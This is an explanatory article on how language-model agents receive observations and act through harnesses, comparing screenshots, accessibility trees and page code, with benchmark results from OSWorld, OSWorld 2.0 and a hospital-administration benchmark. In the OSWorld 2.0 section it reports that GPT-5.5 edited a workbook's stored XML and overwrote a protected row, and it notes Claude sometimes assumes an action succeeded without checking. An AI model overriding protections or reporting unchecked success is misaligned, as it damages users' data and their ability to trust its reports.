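# What AI agents can perceive and do through screens, terminals, tools and robots

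## How does a language-model agent receive information and act on it?

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over several steps and chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes these choices. A language model is a mathematical function, fitted to very large amounts of text, that takes in text (and often images) and outputs text. Other software gathers information about the surroundings, passes it to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions it specifies, because the model cannot by itself open a file, look at a screen or move a robot's arm. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do agents that operate websites, desktop programs and machines.

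Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as a system that wraps one or more model calls with external interaction, and lists "deciding what the model sees" among the harness's duties. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, puts this duty first in its definition of a harness, and adds that changing the harness can improve an agent's performance without changing the model. An observation is whatever the harness shows the model at one step, such as a line of text or a picture of a screen.

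### One small task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent follows. The harness writes a prompt, which is the full input for one call to the model. A converter turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces further tokens, and the converter turns these back into text. That text is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool request. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, follows much the same cycle, but after each tool result it also checks whether the accumulated text has passed a set length and needs shortening.

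Suppose a user asks the agent to rename the file `draft` to `final` and check the result. The environment is the computer, including its folders, permissions and running programs, and the environment's state is its condition at any moment. The opening prompt might resemble Codex's, which contains descriptions of the available tools, general instructions, a text on the agent's permissions, and a short note giving the current folder and the name of the shell (the program that interprets typed commands). To run the commands, this example uses the sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who connect Claude models to a command line.

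| Model call | What the harness has newly added to the prompt | What the model writes | What happens on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tool descriptions, instructions, the current folder, the user's request | A request to run `mv draft final` | The harness runs the command. The file's name changes and the command prints nothing. |
| Second | The model's own request and an empty result | A request to run `ls`, which lists the folder | Nothing changes. The command prints two names. |
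| Third | The request for `ls` and the text `budget`, `final` | A message to the user that the file has its new name | Nothing changes, and the loop ends. |

At the first call, the model has no list of the folder's contents and has the name `draft` only because the user typed it. At the second call, the only sign that the renaming worked is an empty string. This is some evidence of success, because `mv` prints nothing when it succeeds and would have produced an error message if `draft` had not existed. Anthropic's sample code returns printed text and error messages but not the exit status, the number a program uses to report success or failure. The listing at the third call is the first output from the computer that contains the new name.

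The model keeps none of this between calls. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns a "stateless" model into an agent capable of long tasks. Bolin explains that the Codex harness resends the whole conversation at every call, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The agent's only record of having run `mv` is a passage in that prompt. The whole prompt has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, including both input and output. An agent may call tools hundreds of times for a single user request, which can exhaust the window.

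### The model writes a request and the harness acts

When the model writes `mv draft final`, the file keeps its old name until the harness finds the command in the model's output, decides to allow it and passes it to the shell to run. The harness can stop at any of these steps. Anthropic suggests that developers allow only commands on an explicit list, and gives a sample list of nine. That list includes `ls` but not `mv`, so a harness using it would run `ls` to check the file's name but refuse to rename the file.

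Agents that operate a desktop also rely on another program to carry out their actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 actions, such as clicking, typing and taking a screenshot. To click, the model writes a pair of coordinates, and the developer's application moves the pointer and presses the button. The model may get back only the text "OK", which confirms that the application carried out the click but not what happened as a result. The model needs another screenshot to see whether a menu opened, the click landed on the wrong button or the page didn't respond. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and recommends instructing it to take and assess a screenshot after every step.

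The model can also request several actions before it sees the result of any of them. For example, one reply may ask for a click on a search box, some typing and a screenshot. The typing goes to whatever the click selected, so the model is guessing that the click will select the search box. Anthropic tells developers that if the click returns an error, they should skip the remaining actions and mark each as not executed. But a click on the wrong box raises no error, so the typing goes ahead.

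The model can receive a reply before a command has finished. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, a command still running after two minutes, the default limit, usually moves to the background. The model then receives a notice that the command has moved, with the location of its output file. The command continues to change the computer while the model chooses its next action.

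### Where information drops out

Most of the environment's state never enters the loop, because the harness collects only what a tool call or a fixed rule specifies. After `ls`, the model in the example has two names but not the size, contents or owner of either item. Some information is left out deliberately. When Claude Code controls a user's screen, Anthropic has it hide the other applications and exclude the terminal window from every screenshot, so that the model does not receive pictures of its own output. An agent can also delegate work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. Anthropic notes that the first agent receives the final answer but none of the commands that led to it. The same reference describes an optional memory limit on Linux. When commands cannot stay under the limit, the operating system kills one of them, and the result does not show that the limit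 was the cause.

Large images can lose detail before they reach the model. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude models use one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, and that models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568 tokens per image. A common full-screen image of 1920 by 1080 pixels would need 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, so it is shrunk to 1456 by 819 pixels. This leaves about 57 per cent of the original pixels and reduces a letter 12 pixels high to about 9. Models on the high-resolution tier accept up to 4,784 tokens and can take the same image at full size. The computer-use tool also offers a zoom action that returns one region of the screen at full resolution, but the model has to call this action, so it needs some sign that the region is worth reading.

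Tools often shorten long output before passing it to the model. In Claude Code, a successful command can return roughly 30,000 characters directly. According to Anthropic, if the output is longer, the model receives a short preview from the start and the path of a file with the rest, which it can search. If a failed command produces more than about 10,000 characters, the model gets only an excerpt from the beginning and the end, with no file, so it may not see an error in the middle of a long log unless it runs the command again. The simpler sample code in the guide to the bash tool keeps the first 100 lines and adds a note with the total number of lines, so it can cut off the summary of failures that some test programs print at the end.

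Observations that reach the model can disappear later. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that, by default, starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. It replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders and keeps the latest three. The model's own requests normally stay, so the prompt may still show that the model ran `ls` but not what it printed. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot takes 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so 56 to 100 screenshots would reach the threshold.

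Compaction goes further and replaces the entire conversation with a summary. In an example from Anthropic, it shortens a conversation from nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. The company advises against it for tasks that depend on exact recall of early details. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the original conversation, but users cannot read the item to check.

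Shortening results can also help, because irrelevant material in the prompt can distract the model. Anthropic gives this as one reason for clearing old results. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, cites a system named TACO that compresses observations. In its own tests, TACO used fewer tokens and answered more accurately. A cut does harm if a later step needs the missing part, and the harness usually makes the cut before anyone can know whether one will.

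### Partial observability

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model in decision theory for an agent that must act without direct access to the state of its environment. Jansen (2021) lists its seven components in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, following a 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

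| Symbol | Meaning | In the renaming example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the environment | Every possible condition of the computer: file names, contents, permissions, running programs |
| *A* | The available actions | The commands that the model can request, including `mv draft final` and `ls` |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | `mv` very probably renames the file, with a small chance of failure, for instance because another program has just deleted it |
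| *Ω* | The possible observations | Every text that the harness can return, including the empty string |
| *O* | The probability of each observation, given the action and the state that it led to | After a successful `mv`, an empty result; after `ls`, the names in the folder |
| *R* | The reward for taking an action in a state | 1 for the action that leaves the file as the user wanted it, 0 for any other |
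| *γ* | The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards | A value below 1 makes a prompt renaming worth more than the same renaming after twenty checks |

*T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* takes the environment from state *s* to state *s′*, and *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) is the probability that the agent then receives observation *o*. The environment is partially observable when the agent cannot tell from its observations which state the environment is in. Jansen illustrates *O* with a cup of tea. Touching it gives a reading of hot, warm or cool, while a thermometer gives 70 °C. The tea is in the same state both times, but the instrument determines how finely the agent can distinguish that state from others.

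The renaming task contains a trap of this kind. Suppose that the folder already held a subfolder with the name `final`. The command `mv draft final` would then move the file into the subfolder, under its old name, and would again print nothing. Write *s*₁ for the state in which the file now has the name `final`, and *s*₂ for the state in which it lies inside the subfolder. Then

*O*(empty | *s*₁, `mv`) = *O*(empty | *s*₂, `mv`) = 1.

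Checking with plain `ls` doesn't help either, because it prints `budget` and `final` in both states without marking which names belong to folders. An agent that assigned a probability to each possible state would have no reason to shift any between *s*₁ and *s*₂, even after two observations that both look like success. Running `ls -l` would distinguish the two states, because it starts a folder's line with the letter d.

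Since a single observation may not fully identify the state, a good action may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ). The standard model lets the agent use all of this history, but a language model works from *c*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ), where *f* is the clearing and summarising that the harness has done by step *t*. (Shrinking an image or cutting a long output belongs under *O*, because it happens before the observation enters the history.) If the model had listed the folder before the renaming, the listing would have shown that an item named `final` already existed. If the harness then cleared that listing, it would remain in *h*ₜ but not in *c*ₜ, and the model would choose its next command without it.

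## What does an agent get from a screenshot, an accessibility tree or a page's code?

An agent that operates websites and desktop programs has to find the right control on each screen and refer to it in a form the harness can act on. The four main ways a harness presents the screen to the model are a picture (a screenshot), a list of interface elements made for screen readers (an accessibility tree), the code of a web page, and a screenshot with a number drawn on each control. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs, gave agents screenshots and accessibility trees. Two of the 2026 comparisons below build on its software or tasks.

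### One dialog box in four forms

Suppose a travel website opens a box titled "Privacy settings" on top of its flight search. The box has a switch for analytics, which is off, and a blue "Confirm" button. Part of the page's "Search flights" button is visible below the box, but it looks dim, and clicking it does nothing until the user closes the box. Designers call a box that blocks the rest of the interface a modal dialog.

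A screenshot of this page is a grid of coloured pixels. It shows the layout, the blue button and the dimmed background, which together suggest that the box should be dealt with first. It doesn't list the names or states of the controls, so the model has to read the word "Confirm", recognise the switch by its shape and work out from its colour that it is off. Anything below the bottom edge of the window is missing. To press a button, the model has to write a pair of coordinates.

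The accessibility tree comes from the operating system or the browser. According to Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, a benchmark of 300 tasks on six platforms, each node holds an element's type, its current state (for example checked, focused or hidden) and its place on the screen. Many harnesses flatten the tree into one line per element. For the travel page, part of the result might be:

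```
dialog  "Privacy settings"  showing       top-left (440, 200)   size 400 x 320
switch  "Analytics"         off, enabled  top-left (760, 300)   size 48 x 24
button  "Confirm"           enabled       top-left (680, 460)   size 120 x 40
button  "Search flights"    enabled       top-left (560, 500)   size 160 x 44
link    "Contact us"        enabled       top-left (80, 1900)   size 90 x 20
```

The list shows that the switch is off, so the model no longer has to guess. It also includes a link far below the visible part of the page. But it leaves out the colours and the dimming, and it shows "Search flights" as an enabled button, just like "Confirm". Unless the website's developers have marked the background as inactive, the list doesn't show that the dialog blocks it.

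The third form is the page's code, or more exactly the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page and that scripts keep changing. The same page might contain:

```
<div role="dialog" aria-label="Privacy settings">
  <button role="switch" aria-checked="false" data-testid="analytics"></button>
  <button class="btn-blue" data-testid="confirm">Confirm</button>
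</div>
<button data-testid="search">Search flights</button>
<p hidden>No flights found.</p>
```

The DOM keeps roles, states and the nesting of elements. It also has identifiers such as `data-testid`, which developers add for automated tests and an agent can use to specify an exact button. It doesn't show how the finished page looks, because the browser works out positions and colours from separate style rules. The last line contains the message "No flights found." The page has not displayed it yet, but a model could mistake it for the result of a search that never ran.

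Numbered marks, which researchers call Set-of-Mark, combine a picture with text. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on Salesforce, a platform for managing customer records. Its browser agents received a screenshot with a numbered box around each interactive element, and a line of text for each number giving the element's attribute and label. On the travel page, the switch might be 1 and "Confirm" 2, so the model can write "click 2" and the harness supplies the coordinates. The program that draws the marks must first find the controls, often by reading the page code or the tree, and any control it misses gets no number. Shen and colleagues caution that marks can also clutter the image or draw a model towards irrelevant marked regions.

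| | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Page code | Screenshot with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Kept | Only as coordinates | Only as nesting | Kept, though marks cover parts of it |
| Colour and images | Kept | Lost, apart from any text descriptions | Lost, apart from style names and file names | Kept |
| Names, roles and states | The model infers them from appearance | Listed, if the developers supplied them | Listed among much else | In the text beside the image |
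| Off-screen or invisible elements | Missing | Often present | Present | Usually missing |
| A reference to "Confirm" | (740, 480) | Its name, identifier or coordinates | `confirm` | 2 |
| Cost in tokens | Depends on image size | Grows with the number of elements | Grows with all the code | The image plus a line per mark |

Anthropic counts one token per patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1280 by 720 screenshot takes 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens regardless of what it shows. The five lines of the tree above take far fewer, but a spreadsheet's tree may take far more because it can list many cells.

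### Why trees can be incomplete, noisy or out of date

An accessibility tree depends on what each program reports to the operating system. If a developer draws a toolbar button as a picture and doesn't name it, the tree lists a button with no name. A drawing program may report its whole canvas as a single element, whatever the user has drawn there. Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, Android and iOS also each have their own accessibility interface. Shen and colleagues found that these interfaces differ in how much they cover and how much noise they return, so they ran their main experiments with screenshots, which every platform can supply.

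Trees can also contain too much. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, describe five faults in flattened trees:

- Positions and sizes invite the model to calculate click coordinates when it has no need to.
- A dialog appears at the same level as the page behind it.
- One visible element can appear several times under different types, for instance as a button and again as a piece of text.
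- Elements that the user cannot see remain in the list.
- Paragraphs bring in long stretches of text that may have nothing to do with the task.

A tree is stale when the interface has changed since the harness read it. If the travel site closes the privacy box by itself, a tree from a second earlier still has a "Confirm" button at (680, 460). A screenshot goes stale in the same way. A tree can also be out of date at the moment the harness reads it, because a program can redraw its window without notifying the accessibility interface. A harness that collects both formats may capture them at slightly different moments, so that the screenshot shows the privacy box but the tree no longer includes it. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, reduces this risk by waiting after each action until windows and outputs have settled.

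### Grounding and its two errors

Grounding means matching a description, such as "the button that saves these settings", to one exact element or screen position. The agent may choose the wrong element, for example by clicking "Search flights" while a dialog blocks it. Or it may choose the right element, such as "Confirm", but click a few pixels outside it.

Takeshita and colleagues observed both errors on a single task, in which a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking form. The agent used Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that accepts images and text. With screenshots, the agent recognised the dialog but gave inaccurate coordinates and kept missing the controls until it ran out of steps. With the flattened tree, it did not recognise that the dialog blocked the page and tried to use the form behind it.

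They also tried LineRetriever, a method in which a second language model selects the lines of the tree that seem relevant to the task. Working from those lines, the agent was unaware of the dialog, so it clicked on the form and nothing changed. It then switched to the keyboard, accidentally moved the focus to the browser's address bar and reloaded the page, which closed the dialog even though the agent had never identified it.

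An agent can also miss when it uses coordinates from a tree. The tree gives the top-left corner of "Confirm" as (680, 460), but a click exactly there may not register if the button has rounded corners. Clicking the centre, at (680 + 120/2, 460 + 40/2) = (740, 480), is safer.

Screenshots add a problem of scale, because the harness often shrinks them before the model receives them. Take a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels and an image of 1280 by 720. The scale factor is

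*k* = 3840 / 1280 = 2160 / 720 = 3.

The image has a ninth of the original pixels, and an icon 16 pixels wide shrinks to 16/3, or about 5 pixels. Five pixels are often too few to tell a floppy disk from a printer, so the model may choose the wrong icon. When it chooses the right one, the harness has to convert the coordinates back:

*x*(screen) = 3 × *x*(image), *y*(screen) = 3 × *y*(image).

An error of one pixel in the image therefore becomes three pixels on the screen. The icon's edge is 8 screen pixels from its centre, so a click that is off by two image pixels (6 on the screen) still hits the icon, but one that is off by three (9 on the screen) misses it. In a tightly packed toolbar, that click lands on the neighbouring icon and the program runs the wrong command. Shen and colleagues list clicks on a nearby control among the most frequent errors of agents that work from screenshots,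 especially in dense documents and diagrams.

A harness can also get the conversion wrong. If it does not multiply by 3, a click that the model aimed at the middle of the image, (640, 360), lands a sixth of the way across and down the real screen. Writing positions as fractions prevents this error. The harness for OS-Omni accepts {"x": 0.5, "y": 0.5}, which means the middle of the screen at any resolution. Fractions do not restore the detail that the icon lost when the image shrank.

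When the model uses a symbolic reference, such as `confirm` or "click 2", the harness finds the element's position. This prevents clicks that land just beside the target, but the model can still name the wrong element.

### What A11y-Compressor changes in the tree

A11y-Compressor is a set of rules that rewrites a flattened accessibility tree before the model receives it. It works in three phases.

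In the first phase, the program looks for modal dialogs. It compares the current tree with the one from the previous step, allowing for scrolling. If more than 30 per cent of the earlier page elements are still present, it treats the two trees as the same screen and scores the new elements. It adds points for element types such as "dialog" or "menu" and for buttons with names such as "OK" or "Cancel", and subtracts points for images and plain labels. If the total reaches a threshold, the program lists the new elements separately as a dialog. A first screen has no earlier tree to compare, so the program searches it for clusters of words such as "cookie", "accept" and "reject".

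In the second phase, the program removes duplicates and clutter. When two elements with similar names lie within 20 pixels of each other, it keeps the one that the user can operate, such as a button rather than the text on top of it. It replaces each element's corner and size with a centre point. It also shortens long paragraphs to the 50 characters on either side of a word from the user's instruction, or to the first 100 characters if no word matches. This can remove text the agent needs. If the user asks for the "cheapest" flight and a long paragraph ends with a sentence about the "lowest fare", the program cuts that sentence because the words do not match.

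The third phase sorts the remaining elements from top to bottom and groups them under headings such as menu bar, folder list or page content. In a spreadsheet, the program keeps only header cells, cells with values and cells relevant to the instruction.

Takeshita and colleagues tested the result with Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 OSWorld tasks. They allowed 15 steps per attempt and counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded.

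| Observation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% |
| LineRetriever | 15.1% |
| Flattened tree | 15.6% |
| A11y-Compressor | 20.7% |

The compressed tree used about 22 per cent of the original's tokens and stayed at roughly 3,500 tokens or fewer in every application. The agent first tried to close the privacy dialog, then set the necessary switches and confirmed.

The agent solved 74 tasks, up from 56 with the plain tree, but the gains were uneven. It solved 7 of 23 tasks instead of 2 in the word processor Writer, and 7 of 15 instead of 4 in the mail program Thunderbird. On the 93 tasks that needed several applications, it scored 10.8 per cent with every format. None of the three phases beat the plain tree when used alone. Removing clutter gave 15.6 per cent, while detecting dialogs and grouping elements each gave 13.4 per cent. Takeshita and colleagues report that the agent with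 dialog detection alone got past the dialogs but often failed at a later step.

These results come from one model, and the rules depend heavily on the programs. Takeshita and colleagues wrote the rules using 145 screens from nine kinds of application that the benchmark also covers, but kept those screens separate from the test tasks. Some rules name exact regions of a particular program's window, so a new layout could break them. The method also can't recover colours or icon shapes, because the tree never contained them.

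### Trees against screenshots in hospital paperwork

Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HEALTHADMINBENCH*, found a much larger difference between formats. They built four simulated websites (a patient-record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service) and set 135 administrative tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment. They gave the model either screenshots or a list derived from the accessibility tree, in which each control had a stable `data-testid` identifier. With the same kind of general guidance on using the portals, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9 per cent of the tasks using the list and 14.8 per cent using screenshots. The other models also generally did better with the list.

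Much of this difference may come from the actions the agent had to take rather than from what the model could perceive. The version with the list had single commands for downloading a file, uploading it and returning to the previous page, while the version with screenshots had only mouse and keyboard actions. The list also covered the whole page, so the agent rarely had to scroll. With screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 15 tasks on orders for medical equipment, all of which required transferring documents.

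Bedi and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark with Anthropic's own computer-use tool, which again supplied only screenshots. The model completed 49 tasks (36.3 per cent). In the benchmark's own harness, it had completed 20 with screenshots and 70 with the list, so changing the harness alone narrowed the 50-task gap between the two formats by 29.

The list was also better than what most agents would get in practice. Bedi and colleagues note that real medical and insurance portals do not usually expose such clean and stable identifiers.

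### Does a second format help?

Rahman and colleagues added the tree to the screenshot, whereas the hospital tests replaced one format with the other. Their 275 tasks ran on an Ubuntu desktop and required agents to load data, write and run code, draw charts or train statistical models, with a limit of 15 actions. Nine commercial models attempted the tasks with and without the tree.

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Change (points) |
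|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 50.55% | 56.70% | +6.15 |
| GPT-5 | 23.63% | 29.81% | +6.18 |
| GPT-4o | 19.34% | 24.54% | +5.20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.20% | 19.03% | +3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.49% | 20.81% | +6.32 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 8.13% | 6.61% | −1.52 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.55% | 4.64% | +0.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.17% | 9.21% | +6.04 |
| o4-mini | 1.82% | 2.55% | +0.73 |

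Adding the accessibility tree usually helped. Six models gained between 3.8 and 6.3 points, two hardly changed, and OpenAI's agent did slightly worse. Its loss was only about four tasks, which could be chance.

The results for individual programs vary more. In Jupyter, a notebook program for running code, the tree raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 2.4 to 31.3 per cent and lowered GPT-4o's from 39.2 to 27.5 per cent. In the code editor VS Code, Gemini's score barely changed and GPT-4o's rose from 14.7 to 23.9 per cent. Only about 52 tasks used Jupyter, so GPT-4o's fall there amounts to about six tasks. Even so, the tree's effect seems to depend on the combination of model and program. Some of the variation may arise because the tree makes every prompt longer, and irrelevant text can distract a model.

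How much a second format can help also depends on why an agent fails. Rahman and colleagues inspected failed runs by hand and attributed 97 to 98 per cent of the open models' failures to grounding. These models had only screenshots because their software did not accept accessibility trees. GPT-4o also failed mainly at grounding, even with the tree. GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet more often got the commands, code or reasoning wrong, and a better description of the buttons does little to prevent those errors.

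Newer models can do a great deal with screenshots alone. In OS-Omni, Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8 per cent of the Linux tasks from screenshots, compared with 74.6 per cent for the human participants. Qwen3-VL-32B's 7 per cent on the OSWorld tasks, which also ran on a Linux desktop, therefore reflects the limits of that model more than the limits of screenshots. On iPhones, however, the best model in OS-Omni, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 41.7 per cent of the tasks and the human participants 75.2 per cent. The benchmark's software can also supply trees, screenshots with trees, or numbered marks, but Shen and colleagues report scores only for screenshots, so it is unknown whether a tree would narrow the gap on iPhones.

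## How well do agents cope with interfaces built for human senses?

Designers of graphical interfaces expect a user who watches the screen constantly, steers a pointer by eye and knows that a grey button does nothing. A language-model agent gets occasional snapshots, learns the result of a click only afterwards, and can apply a colour convention only if the harness shows it the colour. Some researchers want websites to offer agents a separate interface, some want one interface that both people and agents can read, and others expect agents to manage with screenshots.

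### What a graphical interface assumes about its user

Programs show much of their information briefly or only on request. A message such as "Saved" may fade after a few seconds because the designer expects someone to be looking, and the agent sees it only if the harness takes a screenshot in time. Other text appears only while the pointer rests on an icon or a menu is open. A person can sweep the pointer along a toolbar and read each label, but an agent needs a separate action and observation for every icon.

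People drag a slider by watching the handle and correcting their hand as it moves. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people perceived responses within 100 to 200 milliseconds as instantaneous, but delays as short as 25 milliseconds made direct manipulation measurably worse. An agent usually sets the start and end of the drag in advance and learns where the handle stopped from its next observation, often seconds later. In *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026), agents succeeded in 3 of 27 attempts at slider tasks across nine implementations of the control. Gao doesn't isolate the cause, so the lack of feedback during the drag is only one possible explanation.

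Agents handle conventions better when they can see them. In the flight-booking example, the agent recognised the privacy dialog from a screenshot but not from the flattened tree, which left out the dimmed background. Gao describes this as a difference between what an interface paints (colour, spacing, shape) and what it declares (names, states and choices that software can read). People rely mostly on what is painted and fill in the gaps from experience. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this habit lets people tolerate ambiguous software on which autonomous agents fail.

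### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 long workflows in desktop programs and on 31 websites that the researchers host. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per workflow, roughly 48 times as long as for a task in the original OSWorld. In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an inbox, matching them to bank charges and recovering employee details from an earlier report. A new email changes the task midway, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another language model.

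The harness gave every model screenshots, allowed 500 steps and paused for three seconds after each action. Programs then checked the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, with a language model judging some open-ended results. If *f* is the share of a task's weighted checkpoints that the agent satisfied, the two scores are

binary score = (number of tasks with *f* = 1) / 108

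partial score = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*₁₀₈) / 108.

An agent that completes an expense claim but enters one wrong amount can receive a high score under partial-credit scoring and zero under pass/fail scoring.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary score | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
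| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |

Three other models, MiniMax M3, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, each completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best result, earned an average of about 43 per cent credit on the tasks it did not finish, calculated from its two scores as (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6). It typically stopped well short of the end rather than just missing one last detail.

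The same model scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the older benchmark. That figure may be slightly low. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 57 OSWorld-Verified runs that the scoring programs had marked as failures. They judged ten of those verdicts wrong, eight because the agent had found a valid solution and two because the task was broken.

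Batching several actions between screenshots nearly halved the number of steps for Claude Opus 4.8, while its tool calls rose from 191 to 482 per task and its scores went up slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 also completed more tasks with batching, although its partial score hardly changed. These gains amount to two to five tasks and may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that looking at the screen less often hurt performance overall. Most of the benchmark's interfaces stay still while the agent works, and only six tasks involve a continuously changing screen.

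Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But agents also struggled with many tasks that a skilled person finishes within half an hour, with an average partial score below 0.3 on 44.4 per cent of them and above 0.7 on only 11.1 per cent. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the difficulty of these short tasks to demands on sight and timing, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video by eye.

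### Hidden state and work behind the screen

Hidden state means facts that affect what happens next but do not appear in the current observation. To find out whether it caused the failures, the researchers read runs by three models and recorded whether each agent had handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it or never reached it. Failures clustered on four difficulties:

- recovering a fact that the instructions don't give, such as an employee's details in an old report;
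- keeping track of many items, such as a long set of purchase orders;
- deciding between conflicting sources;
- noticing that the task has changed, for instance through a new chat message.

The paper concludes that the agents could mostly operate the interface and write code, but lost track of the task. Dong, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in older benchmarks, where agents made more errors in planning and verification than in finding and operating controls. But *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, still found click errors among the main ways they failed.

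Every model in OSWorld 2.0 worked from screenshots, so the experiment can't show how many of these failures another format would have prevented. An accessibility tree might have made the employee's details easier to read once the old report was open, but the agent would still have had to think of opening it.

Clicks made up 27.4 per cent of the agents' actions, terminal commands (which bypass the graphical interface) 24.7 per cent, keyboard shortcuts 14.0 per cent and waiting 13.9 per cent. When the researchers divided runs into five-step stretches and classified each by its purpose, finding things on the screen was the most common (15.5 per cent), ahead of carrying out the work (10.1 per cent) and checking it (9.8 per cent). No model spent more than 7 per cent of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

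GPT-5.5 used code, files or programming interfaces for 78 per cent of its work, while Claude Opus 4.7 used those methods and the graphical interface for about 37 per cent each. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent for Opus. It did well where the data had a clear structure, but did worse when a constraint appeared only in the visible workflow.

In one task, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new rules arrived by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the XML text that stores the workbook's contents and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. The researchers ran each model once and caution that a model's way of working is hard to separate from its general ability, so the comparison doesn't prove that editing the file directly caused GPT-5.5's errors.

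### Scores since June 2026

Newer models do considerably better, but most of their scores come from the companies that sell them. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official table had not changed since 25 June. Steel, which runs a separate tracker, lists these results among the highest:

| Model or agent | Who ran the test | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
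| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the offline part of the benchmark | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |

The test conditions can matter as much as the choice of model. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark but did not build the models it tested, recorded a binary score of 31.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports 39.6 per cent for the same model in a table reproduced by the software company Vellum. This eight-point difference is twice the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Snorkel's tests. Excluding Anthropic's modified run, the best binary scores have risen from about a fifth of the tasks in June to about a third.

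### A separate interface for agents

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, argue that websites should offer an "agentic web interface" designed for software users. A screenshot doesn't show the contents of a closed menu, while a page's code can exceed a million tokens, much of it irrelevant to the task. At $2 per million tokens, sending that much code at each of 20 steps would cost

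20 × 1,000,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $40.

This is a strong argument against sending whole pages of code but a weak one against sending screenshots. At the same price per token, twenty images of 1,196 tokens each would cost about 5 cents if the harness sent each image once.

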